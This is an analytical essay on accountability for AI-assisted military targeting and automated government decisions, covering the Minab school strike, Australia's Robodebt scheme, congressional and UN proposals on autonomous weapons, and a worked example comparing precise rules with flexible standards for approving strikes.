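Strong evidence, including every press account based on inside sources, points to a failure of data. The evidence that people failed to check the data is nearly as strong. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that old imagery is common in military operations and that targeters are supposed to treat it as only a starting point. He called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

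The software's role is the least certain, and it depends largely on what happened to the database warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes them as embedded in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, so officers there presumably saw them. Yet some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, which it did not do. If Maven dropped the warnings when it imported the data, an officer later in the process would have seen an entry without them. If Maven displayed them and the officer clicked past, the failure was human. A copy of the officer's screen would probably show which happened.

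A log of individual approvals would not explain why the officers had so little time. To find out, investigators also need the orders that set the pace and the decisions that cut the civilian-harm staff.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong because its method was unlawful. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, and the calculation worked as its designers intended, so better logs would not have exposed the problem.

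From 2015 the Australian government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person could not explain the difference, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. If a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then claimed benefits in the second half while earning nothing, the system would assume that she had earned A$500 a fortnight all year and bill her for benefits to which she was fully entitled. Officials had previously done more to check such discrepancies themselves, often with employers, but now recipients had to find old payslips to prove that they owed nothing.

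Several reviews could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging might not be lawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. An appeal by the department would have led to a public ruling, but it did not appeal and kept using averaging on everyone else. A claimant's appeal could cancel that person's debt without ending the practice, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not easily learn of them.

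The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also examined the scheme in 2017 but did not settle whether it was legal. Ministers cited the Ombudsman's report in the scheme's defence, and a royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The government conceded this only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

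The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid A$112 million in a class action settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, when some people had already waited nearly ten years.

In July 2023, the royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and a system for alerting senior government lawyers to important tribunal rulings.

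Parliament has enacted part of this. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024 and must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law. That requirement would have made Carney's rulings much harder to ignore. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require organisations to disclose when they use computer programs to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. The government published a consultation paper on the wider framework in November 2024, but there still appears to be no general statute.

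In June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it for possible wrongdoing. Its inspector found that the commissioner, who had a past association with one of the six, had not fully removed himself from the matter. A former High Court judge reconsidered the decision, and an investigation began in February 2025.

### Secrecy and speed in war

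Military officers could reasonably object that, unlike staff in a benefits office, they have no time for paperwork when their headquarters is under fire. Software can record most of the items in the sample automatically, since it already handles the data and registers clicks. The main burden is typing reasons, which at ten seconds for each of 300 recommendations would take 50 minutes of a ten-hour shift. An army could reduce that by asking for written reasons only when an officer approves a strike or dismisses a warning. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles could explain their decisions afterwards, using the automatic log to help them remember.

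Secrecy is a stronger objection, because a complete log of targets and intelligence sources would be very valuable to an enemy. But that is a reason to restrict who can read the log and store its most sensitive parts separately. Inspectors general and members of the relevant congressional committees can already handle classified material, and the Democratic senators who wrote to Hegseth about Minab asked only for an unclassified account. Too much secrecy can also harm operations. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the strike, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used them to avoid another mistake.

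Officers who fear punishment may write reasons that reveal nothing. The US Air Force deals with a similar problem after serious crashes by running two inquiries. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality to learn the cause, while a separate board gathers evidence for legal purposes and produces a public report. The same division could work for strikes, provided the safety board's promise is not used to hide basic facts from victims' families.

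Minab is evidence that war leaves time for review. Analysts completed two assessments in the first week, and the general's report was ready by April. The Associated Press (2026) found that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, but that more than 120 days later the administration had still not directly accepted blame. Redress requires at least that it accept blame, and the families have no right of appeal to demand this. The measures that followed the year's controversies include a repository of military AI incidents, which Congress is considering. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) surveys some of these measures. Any such rule needs a deadline for an unclassified summary, perhaps 90 days after the strike, which only someone outside the command that carried out the strike should be able to extend.

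## Defence proposals in Congress and at the United Nations

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included the repository of military AI incidents in a framework it added to its draft of the annual defence bill. Congress passes such a bill almost every year to authorise military spending, so members who want to change Pentagon policy try to attach proposals to it. At the United Nations, states have discussed rules on autonomous weapons since 2014. By early December 2026, neither effort had produced a binding rule on who must approve an attack that AI recommends or carries out.

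### The Senate committee's text

Most of the committee's wording came from Democrats. On 8 June Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons, his counterpart on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, introduced a bill on military AI. Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted text that largely follows their bill, along with substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee approved the full defence bill by 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it despite the AI rules, objecting to its $1.15 trillion cost and to a lack of transparency over the war with Iran, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

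Republicans could accept the text partly because it does little to discourage autonomous weapons. It largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for them and urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, though its rules set conditions for that expansion.

One clause in the committee's text would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas Directive 3000.09 mainly requires that weapons be designed to allow such judgment. Under the clause, an inspector who found officers approving a target every 20 seconds would have a legal basis for asking whether they were exercising any judgment. The text explains the phrase by listing what systems must be able to do, but it doesn't say how much judgment is appropriate for a particular attack.

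Systems would also have to enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", a phrase that O'Shaughnessy and Oyer trace to Kelly. The wording is unclear because people usually speak of exercising authority, not responsibility. If it means authority, a commander must be able to refuse or stop an attack, but if it only means that someone answers for the result, an army could comply by naming an officer, as with NATO's principle. Either reading would fit the explanation given by Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, who told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that Congress was responding to a fear of legal exposure if autonomous systems killed civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

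The clauses on supervision are more concrete. Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, and shut it down. The system must have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control and give its controllers adequate monitoring data. These requirements would seriously constrain the hypothetical drone that hunts rocket launchers over a desert, because nobody could supervise it or take manual control if the enemy jammed its radio link. Its engineers could program it to fly home when it loses the link, but armies want autonomy largely so that drones can keep fighting through jamming. The Pentagon would have to decide whether it is good enough for an operator to have control only until the jamming starts.

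The text would also require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. For a neural network, the "logic" may be little more than the model version, the inputs and the score, but an investigator could use those to rerun the model. As Liang describes it, the clause covers the system's side of the decision. The records would therefore include the old satellite image behind a bad recommendation, but not necessarily the fact that an officer spent 39 seconds reviewing that recommendation.

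The committee would turn the directive's senior review into law and add criteria for verification and evaluation. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the services that buy weapons, would have to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This comes close to the independent tester that retrained models need. But the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, so it might not be able to afford the trials.

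Writing the senior review into law would also limit the rewrite of the directive that the White House ordered in June, because the Pentagon could no longer abolish the review by itself. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer go further, writing that Kelly's provision would effectively override the White House's order by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain. That seems too strong, because "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never guaranteed that a person approves each attack.

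The incident repository would collect data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are particularly valuable because they are more common than disasters, and people may be more willing to report them when nobody has died. But the repository could miss cases like the strike on the school in Minab. If the software processed an outdated entry as its designers intended, an officer might not report a system failure. The Pentagon should therefore count bad data as a failure of the system that relied on it.

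The same bill contains the ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Another section, from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, requires the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the retention of "essential warfighter skills". Losing these skills would weaken human review as well as fighting, because an analyst who no longer interprets images without help will be worse at noticing when the software is wrong.

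The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals, according to Liang, although surveillance was one of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. Just Security said in July that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians.

### The House version and the negotiated bill

The House text, which Liang describes as sparer, requires the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems and military AI, taking into account many of the subjects in the Senate text. If the Army wanted a drone without manual control, under the Senate text it would have to meet the statute's requirements or persuade Congress to change them, while under the House text officials would have to consider the question but could decide that manual control was unnecessary. Since the White House had already ordered a new directive, the House text would mostly add a list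 of subjects to consider.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. It says the text is based on the committee's June bill and the version that the House passed on 22 July, so the negotiators appear to have worked from a Senate bill that the full Senate had never voted on. The committee did not say in its announcement what the negotiators did with the rules on autonomous weapons.

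The opening titles of the agreed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), include section headings on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and a plan for army formations built around drones. No heading in the title on research and testing mentions human judgment, responsibility for the use of force or AI incidents. One heading in that title mentions a "test and evaluation repository", but it ties the repository to the Pentagon's centre for managing test facilities, so this is probably not a repository of AI incidents.

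These headings are weak evidence about the Senate's framework, because Congress often puts AI rules in later titles. Its 2024 statement of policy on AI and nuclear safeguards, for example, was in a title on space, strategic programmes and intelligence. It is too early to say whether the negotiators kept, weakened or dropped the committee's rules. The joint explanatory statement accompanying the bill should help to settle this, since negotiators use it to explain how they resolved differences between the two versions. When the committee released the text, both chambers still had to vote on it.

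Outside groups continued to press for stricter rules. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to use this bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. If the final text leaves most of the detail to the Pentagon, the rules will depend largely on the new directive.

### Two tiers in the UN draft

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. It works by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains that the Netherlands, which chaired the group, revised a "rolling text" from session to session.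 Because the mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, states that opposed a treaty could help draft a text that closely resembled one.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) is a draft that applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which it defines much as the US directive does. It follows a "two-tier" approach, prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest. The first tier prohibits using any such weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, or using one when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires.

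The second tier allows other autonomous weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should ensure this through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing what the law requires;
- limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through learning during use;
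- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or neutralise itself.

The desert drone could probably meet these conditions. Its commander has already set an area, a one-hour time limit and one type of target, but would also have to set a maximum number of attacks. Nobody would need to watch each attack. The draft is more lenient than the Senate text about a drone that loses its radio link, because it allows the drone to deactivate itself, while the Senate text calls for manual control.

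Human Rights Watch (2026) called the structure a valuable framework and urged states to adopt it or something stronger. Yet the first tier adds little to existing law, which prohibits attacks on civilians and the use of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The draft would mainly help by getting states to agree on how these general rules apply to autonomous weapons.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that an earlier draft, from November 2024, would have banned the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgment. The December 2025 draft mentions human control only among the conditions for use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected in January that the newer draft does not make clear that a lack of control warrants a ban. Without such a ban, an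 opponent of a particular weapon would have to show that it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which is hard to do without the manufacturer's test results.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the next major draft, from July 2026, as a basis for negotiating a treaty. That draft restored a requirement for systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which Human Rights Watch had asked for. But it no longer included a clause that restricted the weapons to military objects, and it did not prohibit weapons that target people.

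The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are likely to remain lawful targets while the weapon is in the air. By contrast, a civilian bus may be a lawful target when it carries soldiers in the morning, but not when it carries schoolchildren in the afternoon. The morning's assessment would therefore not be a safe basis for launching a weapon against the bus at noon.

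It would also ban any autonomous weapon triggered by the presence or proximity of a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not seriously risk breaking the law, because soldiers who surrender or are wounded become protected. It adds that police forces might acquire these weapons and that armed groups could misuse them. The point about surrender is the most persuasive, because whether a soldier is a lawful target can depend on a raised hand, whereas a tank's shape changes little when it becomes one.

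### What changed in September

The draft became weaker still in the experts' final week, which ended on 4 September. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, announced on 3 September that he had removed a paragraph, according to a transcript of that day's session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria's delegate said that the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Under the December version of this rule, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that could not comply with the law of war.

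In den Bosch explained that some states rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text. Switzerland called the revised version the minimum basis for going further and wanted the final text to keep the two-tier approach of clear prohibitions and effective regulation.

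In a transcribed UN session shortly before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch said he understood the definition to depend on what a system can do. He said the group had rejected proposals to define these weapons by their purpose or main function. This makes the definition stronger than it might have been, because it avoids the gap that the word "intended" leaves in the US directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. The Altius drone would seem to fall under the UN definition even if an operator decides on each attack.

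He also explained that, as in the US directive, a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack chose a specific group of targets, but not if they only gave the weapon a category of target. The desert drone is therefore autonomous under both texts.

Turkey joined the consensus but recorded several reservations. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war, and do not require constant direct human control over every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also opposed treating the text as a step towards a binding treaty. The word order may matter, because "human" plausibly describes both nouns in the December draft's "human judgement and control", but with "control and human judgment" a state could argue that software may supply the control.

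The group adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

### The November review conference

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties. Under the consensus rule, that majority could not start negotiations by itself.

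The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, shows that states held opposing positions well before the conference. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that each state should choose its own forms of human control. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Austria replied that another round of discussion without a treaty as its goal would not settle the remaining disputes. China supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, without saying whether it should lead to a treaty. Britain wanted further work that kept broad support.

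The review conference met in Geneva in the third week of November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told him about closed meetings.

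According to Løvold, a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. On Friday they considered a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed sure what that was.

At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States.

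The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than the change of verb. Diplomats "elaborating" an instrument can still produce a treaty, but the new wording does not commit them to either tier of the draft, and they could end up with a list of good practices. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The old mandate covered only elements of an instrument, so a mandate for an instrument with a deadline is some progress. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, dismissed the result as a two-year delay.

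Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people will have to act outside the CCW. States that could not get full bans under the CCW wrote separate treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither, and would probably stay out of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could still bind dozens of other states and discourage companies in those countries from making the weapons.

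### Political declarations

Governments have also made non-binding promises about military AI. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia.

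Under the declaration, states should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and test systems for as long as they are in use. Personnel should understand a system well enough to make informed judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. States should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and deactivate the system responsible. Unlike the UN draft, the declaration covers military AI in general, including software that only gives advice. Each state judges for itself whether it has kept its commitments.

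A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action there. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 states endorsed a somewhat more specific "blueprint for action", but China did not.

Support fell sharply at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its 20 principles, which affirm human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The United States had already promised most of this in its own declaration, so its refusal suggests a change in its attitude to such commitments more than an objection to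 particular terms.

### The proposals against the five questions

The table compares what each proposal covers, who decides, what that person receives, how officials approve a system and how the results are reviewed. The UN column uses the December 2025 draft, the last before the 2026 changes.

| Question | Senate committee text | House text | UN draft | 2023 declaration | REAIM 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
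| Which decisions? | Autonomous weapons and military AI; reach over decision support uncertain | Left largely to the Pentagon | Use of autonomous weapons only | Military AI, including decision support | Military AI in general |
| Who decides? | Commanders and operators; no office named | Left largely to the Pentagon | People in a responsible chain of command; no office named | A responsible human chain of command; no office named | A clear chain of command; no office named |
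| What time and information? | Monitoring data; no minimum time | Left largely to the Pentagon | Training and understandable displays; no minimum time | Training on limits and automation bias; no minimum time | Training; no minimum time |
| What prior approval? | Senior review and operational testing | An updated Pentagon directive | Legal review and realistic testing | Legal review, testing and senior oversight | Risk assessment and testing |
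| What later review? | Target-selection records and an incident repository | Left largely to the Pentagon | Internal investigation of possible violations | Auditable methods and documentation | Sharing information on national oversight |

None of the proposals names the office that must approve an attack. An international text can reasonably leave this open because armies have different ranks and structures, but it could still require each state to designate an office and publish the designation. The lack of any rule on time is harder to defend. The UN draft limits how many attacks a weapon may make by itself, but not how many recommendations an officer must clear in a shift.

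The proposed rules that would be strongest also cover decision support the least. The two declarations clearly include decision support but are not binding. The UN draft would be the basis for any treaty, but it would not apply to software such as Lavender. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI. After the November conference, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots listed "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies already on the battlefield, although much of that AI falls outside the draft.

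There are practical reasons to keep the treaty narrow. States needed three years to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and "decision support" could include everything from Lavender to a weather forecast. Armies are also more secretive about how they choose targets than about most of their weapons. But Congress doesn't need Russia's consent, and it could limit its rules to software that singles out a person or object to attack. The committee's requirements for records, testing and incident reports would suit such software. Congress would need to replace the requirement for manual control, perhaps with a power to suspend the software and return to ordinary analysis.

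## Precise rules or flexible standards: the arguments and a worked example

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Senate committee's text repeats the phrase. Commanders must interpret it in each case, and lawyers call this kind of requirement a standard. With a rule, lawmakers decide in advance what is required, for example that two officers confirm every target.

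### When each costs less

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the best-known economic account of this choice, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, lawmakers do this before anyone acts. With a standard, a court or an inspector does it afterwards, and until then people have to predict the answer. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to use, both for the people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later.

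It follows that a rule is a better investment the more often people will use it. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, r and s the costs of applying each once, and n the number of uses. The rule is cheaper overall if:

n(s − r) > R − S

Suppose it takes 2,000 staff hours to write a rule for checking AI-recommended targets and 200 to write a standard. Suppose also that an officer needs one minute to apply the rule but five to work out what the standard requires. The rule then saves time overall after 27,000 uses. US forces and their Israeli allies struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war, so at that rate, with one check per target, they would pass 27,000 early in the third month. A decision that comes up twice in a decade, such as whether to shut down a command system in the middle of a campaign, would never be made often enough to make up for the extra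 hours spent writing a detailed rule.

This calculation leaves out the harm that wrong decisions do. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules. But a simple rule will forbid some harmless acts and allow some harmful ones. He treats that as a separate question about how much detail the law contains, since a rule can set different requirements for dozens of situations and a standard can be a single word.

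### The case for precision

Rules are easier to train for than standards. An operator can rehearse reading out a confidence score and a model version until it is automatic, but appropriate judgment is much harder to drill. The Cove argues that Australia's military colleges should teach officers how to handle AI-recommended targets, both when they join and at staff college. It quotes an officer who warns that the training cycle is even slower than the doctrine cycle. Instructors could start with existing policy and law, but these don't yet establish what to teach about a decision that takes seconds.

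Rules also make it easier to place blame fairly. If a rule requires a commander to look at a live image and nobody opened one, an investigator can establish the breach from the log in minutes. A commander who did open the image has a defence if the strike goes wrong. If a rule requires 20 minutes per target but a general has assigned only enough staff for two minutes per target, the general is clearly at fault.

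Precise rules also help allies, because each needs to know whose requirements apply. According to The Cove, Australia has not chosen between the American, British and NATO phrases in its published doctrine. It is also not among the 42 states that called for meaningful human control. Australia's Defence AI Policy, published in March 2026, requires military AI to be lawful, follow the department's values and have proportionate controls, but it sets no operational standard. In practice, Australian commanders follow whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool.

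I would give most weight to how well rules and standards hold up under pressure. If officers spend five minutes on each target in January and 40 seconds in March, a standard that uses the word "appropriate" doesn't have to be reworded. But someone has to sign an amendment to lower a five-minute minimum. Commanders can still ignore a rule, as they reportedly bypassed the database warnings before the strike on the school in Minab. But they leave evidence of a breach, whereas officers who gradually lower a standard may never notice they have done so.

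### The case for flexibility

Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, told UN experts that the United States found it more useful to talk about "appropriate" levels of human judgment than "meaningful human control". He said that many delegations found that phrase subjective and hard to understand, and that the United States shared their concern. He also argued that the relationship between people and a weapon extends through its whole development and use, not just the moment of attack.

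"Appropriate" is surely just as subjective as "meaningful". Meier's other reason is better, because a commander who limits where and when a weapon can operate may influence the outcome more than an operator who watches it fly.

A US government paper from August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, adds that "appropriate" is "a flexible term" because no fixed level of judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and operational settings, and even between functions of one weapon. For instance, a drone might navigate by itself but need someone's approval to fire.

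In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, contrasts the open sky, where sensors can easily tell objects apart, with a ruined city street. A child crouching by the road there could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. An army could write a fairly good rule for shooting down objects that approach a ship at missile speed, but no list of signs could reliably settle what the child is doing.

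These are good reasons not to require one level of judgment everywhere, but the different levels could still be written down. A military could set one procedure for the open sea and another for a city. In Kaplow's terms, the American argument supports a more detailed law, which could be a set of rules.

A more serious problem is that technology changes faster than legal texts. Just Security describes Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopter drones in June 2025. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could also adjust their flight after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with their own vision software, and detonate on impact. A rule that only requires a person to select the target group would not address much of the software's role.

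*The red flag for AI?* (Palmer, 2026) gives an older example, Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865. The Act required someone to walk 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle with a red flag, which limited the vehicle to walking pace. Light vehicles still needed a person on foot in front until 1896. Rules for AI would go out of date much sooner, so they need an expiry date. The White House has already ordered a yearly review of the Pentagon's directive, and detailed rules could have one too.

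Enemies can also exploit a known limit. If an army announces that its AI will never recommend a strike within 50 metres of a civilian, an enemy has a reason to keep civilians within 50 metres of anything it wants to protect. The army could publish the procedure and the offices responsible but keep the numbers secret. The Cove proposes something similar, with its framework published "at the appropriate classification". However, outsiders would then be less able to judge whether the numbers were any good.

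Finally, people can complete a checklist without thinking. The Cove accepts that an army could follow the procedure correctly and still reason badly. It cites Peter Layton, who argues that AI favours easier targets and whatever can be quantified, and encourages a bias towards action in the people who work with it.

Ramos's mistake, which involved no AI, shows how a checklist can fail. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. His decision would have satisfied a rule requiring three matching reports. A better rule would have required him to check whether the reports were independent, since people who expect to see an enemy may interpret any movement as one.

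### Ninety seconds at 2.47 a.m.

The Australian scenario is a good test of both approaches. A commander has 90 seconds to act on an ally's AI recommendation, and the legal officer gets 30 of those seconds. The target is one of seven on a list that a joint headquarters has been working on since the previous shift. The ally's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent 16 hours compiling the target's "pattern of life", a record of movements and routines.

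No procedure exists, so the commander invents one that includes asking the ally's intelligence staff a question, then authorises the strike. The strike goes as planned, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months. The Cove attributes the good outcome to luck, because the next commander might invent a worse procedure.

This improvisation was probably acceptable under the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". But a commander who approved after ten seconds because a confidence score of 0.94 seemed high might also claim to have met that standard, and the phrase alone doesn't specify which checks are required.

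The Cove proposes to fill this gap with a matrix that has three dimensions:

- The phase of targeting: surveillance and reconnaissance, developing a target, acquiring it, engaging it, or assessing the effects.
- The tempo: deliberate, dynamic or time-sensitive.
- The role of the AI: decision support, recommendation, or recommendation with execution.

That makes 45 combinations, each with its own procedure, which the article leaves for Australia's defence department to write. When AI only sorts the intelligence for deliberate work on a target, the procedure might require two analysts and set no deadline. When the AI also carries out a time-sensitive attack, the procedure might let it fire only at incoming missiles, and the commander would authorise this before the shift.

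The matrix addresses the American objection about context while still putting the requirements in writing, but its categories need exact boundaries. The target in the scenario is on a "dynamic list", yet a 90-second limit sounds time-sensitive. Unless the matrix defines tempo in minutes or seconds, a busy unit could choose whichever category has looser requirements.

### The five draft procedures

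While the army waits for the matrix, The Cove suggests that units try out five procedures:

1. The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and any warning about the data. The commander acknowledges each item aloud before authorising the strike.
2. Someone flags the recommendation if an ally supplied it, if nobody knows where the training data came from, or if the model has changed recently. The flag does not stop the strike, but it changes what the unit must document and when it must hold a review.
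3. A second officer checks strikes above a threshold, which can include any recommendation from an ally.
4. The legal officer runs through five questions. They cover whether evidence independent of the AI shows a lawful target, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, where the data came from, whether Australia's rules of engagement allow the strike, and what the officer would ask with ten more seconds.
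5. After the strike, the unit records the model, the score, the evidence and any flags. A higher headquarters combines these records and uses them to improve doctrine.

All five legal questions could apply in the scenario, because the recommendation came from an ally, but there isn't enough time to ask and answer them. They contain 76 words, so reading them aloud at 150 words a minute would take the legal officer about 30 seconds, which is the whole allowance. However, the article describes the questions as examples for units to refine.

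Officers will soon stop noticing the flag if allies supply nearly all of a unit's recommendations, because nearly all of them will carry it. The flag would work better if it required a step before the strike, such as the second officer's check.

### A sample rule, with a clock

A rule for the scenario's place in the matrix could read as follows. The offices and numbers are invented.

1. Australian rules of engagement govern every strike that an Australian commander approves. The unit may use only model versions on its approved list.
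2. Before a target joins the list, an Australian analyst must establish that it is lawful, using at least one source that the model did not select. The commander, with legal advice, must set a limit on expected civilian harm. Both findings expire after six hours.
3. When a recommendation arrives, the operator must state the target number, the score, the model version and any flags. The commander must repeat the flags.
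4. A second officer must check a live image that has not passed through the model, and report whether the target is the same and whether civilians have arrived.
5. The legal officer must say whether anything relevant has changed since the earlier findings. "I don't know" counts as a change.
6. The commander may refuse for any reason, and must refuse if a check fails, if the legal officer reports a change, or if time runs out.
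7. An officer from outside the unit must review the record within 24 hours.

The table shows how long the checks before the strike would take if the unit started from scratch, and how much of the 90 seconds they take under this rule.

| Check | Seconds from scratch | When it happens under the rule | Seconds used of the 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle whose rules apply | 15 | Before the shift | 0 |
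| Confirm that the unit may use this model version | 60 | Before the shift | 0 |
| Examine independent evidence about the target | 1,200 | Before listing | 0 |
| Estimate civilian harm and set the limit | 300 | Before listing | 0 |
| State and acknowledge the recommendation | 15 | On arrival | 15 |
| Check the live image | 20 | On arrival | 20 |
| Give legal advice | 90 | On arrival, changes only | 15 |
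| Ask a question and decide | 20 | On arrival | 20 |
| Total | 1,720 | | 70 |

Done from scratch, the checks take nearly 29 minutes, about 19 times as long as the commander has. Under the rule they take 70 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds for a bad radio connection or a repeated answer. An army should replace my numbers with timings from exercises, preferably ones held at night with tired people.

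The scenario did leave time for the longer checks. The ally's staff worked on the target for 16 hours, and the Australians could have done their own checks during part of that time. If checking the evidence and the estimate of harm took 25 minutes per target, one team could check all seven in just under three hours. The last 90 seconds were so hard mainly because nobody had used the earlier hours for these checks.

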